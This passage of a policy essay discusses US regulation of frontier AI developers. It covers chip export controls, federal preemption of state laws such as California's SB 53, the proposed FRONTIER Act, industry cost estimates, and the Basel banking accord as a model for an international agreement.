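Legislators who worry about China can also protect the American lead directly by restricting sales of advanced chips. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that members of both parties were pushing for stricter export controls, amid allegations that a major customer of Nvidia had helped supply restricted chips to China. Such controls would let the United States slow its competitors while keeping its safety rules, but would also give Chinese companies a stronger reason to develop their own chips.

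### What federal law would change

If Congress replaced state rules on frontier models with federal law, those rules would no longer give developers a reason to prefer Texas to California. California has already done the same to local rules through SB 53, which stops its cities and counties from passing their own rules on catastrophic risks from frontier models.

The Trump administration has tried to achieve something similar without a statute. In an executive order of December 2025, it told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband funding from states whose laws it considered onerous. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides some state AI laws. The privacy group EPIC answered that the commission has no power to override state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's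 *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Political pressure has had more effect. A bill in Utah would have imposed duties much like those of SB 53. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House called the bill "unfixable" in February and that it died in the state senate. No leading frontier developer has its headquarters in Utah, so the state had little research to lose, though it might have lost access to some products. Fear of relocation should restrain California much more than Utah.

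Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, warned at a debate on 1 December that services might withdraw from states whose rules were too hard to follow. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Schruers gave the example of laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they can collect to do so. This is a good argument for consistent rules, but it concerns where companies offer products more than where they do research.

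His group's chief economist estimated that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions and covers every kind of state AI law, so it is very weak evidence about where developers would put frontier research.

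As introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new requirements on developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. On 19 November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed a federal minimum instead, which would let more protective state laws remain in force. Democrats had by then won both houses of Congress, so a complete ban on state rules looks less likely. Under a federal minimum, developers would face different rules in different states, but most of those rules would apply based on where developers sell their products, so moving a laboratory to another state would still gain them little.

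Federal law could do more about models that nobody sells. The July summary from Rep. Trahan's office defines a frontier developer as any entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce that has trained or started training a frontier model. An American laboratory with no customers would probably qualify, because it buys chips and computing from other states. Its main way to avoid the law would be to leave the country, which is far harder than leaving California. But the bill's heavier duties would depend on revenue.

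An international agreement would also make leaving the country less useful. In 2026 Senator Scott Wiener and legislators from New York and Illinois asked the leading laboratories to negotiate a pacing agreement among themselves and let third parties verify it, without waiting for governments. Wiener's office said this would not replace laws or international action. The pacing agreement would reduce the fear of falling behind a rival that had signed, but not one that had refused.

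Banking offers a partial model for an international agreement on AI. In the 1980s American regulators wanted banks to hold more capital but feared putting them at a disadvantage against Japanese banks. In 1988, officials from a dozen countries agreed in Basel on a common capital minimum of 8% of a bank's risk-weighted assets. The United States and Britain had a strong bargaining position because foreign banks wanted to operate in New York and London. A country that hosted a secretive AI laboratory with no foreign customers would have much less to lose by staying out of an agreement.
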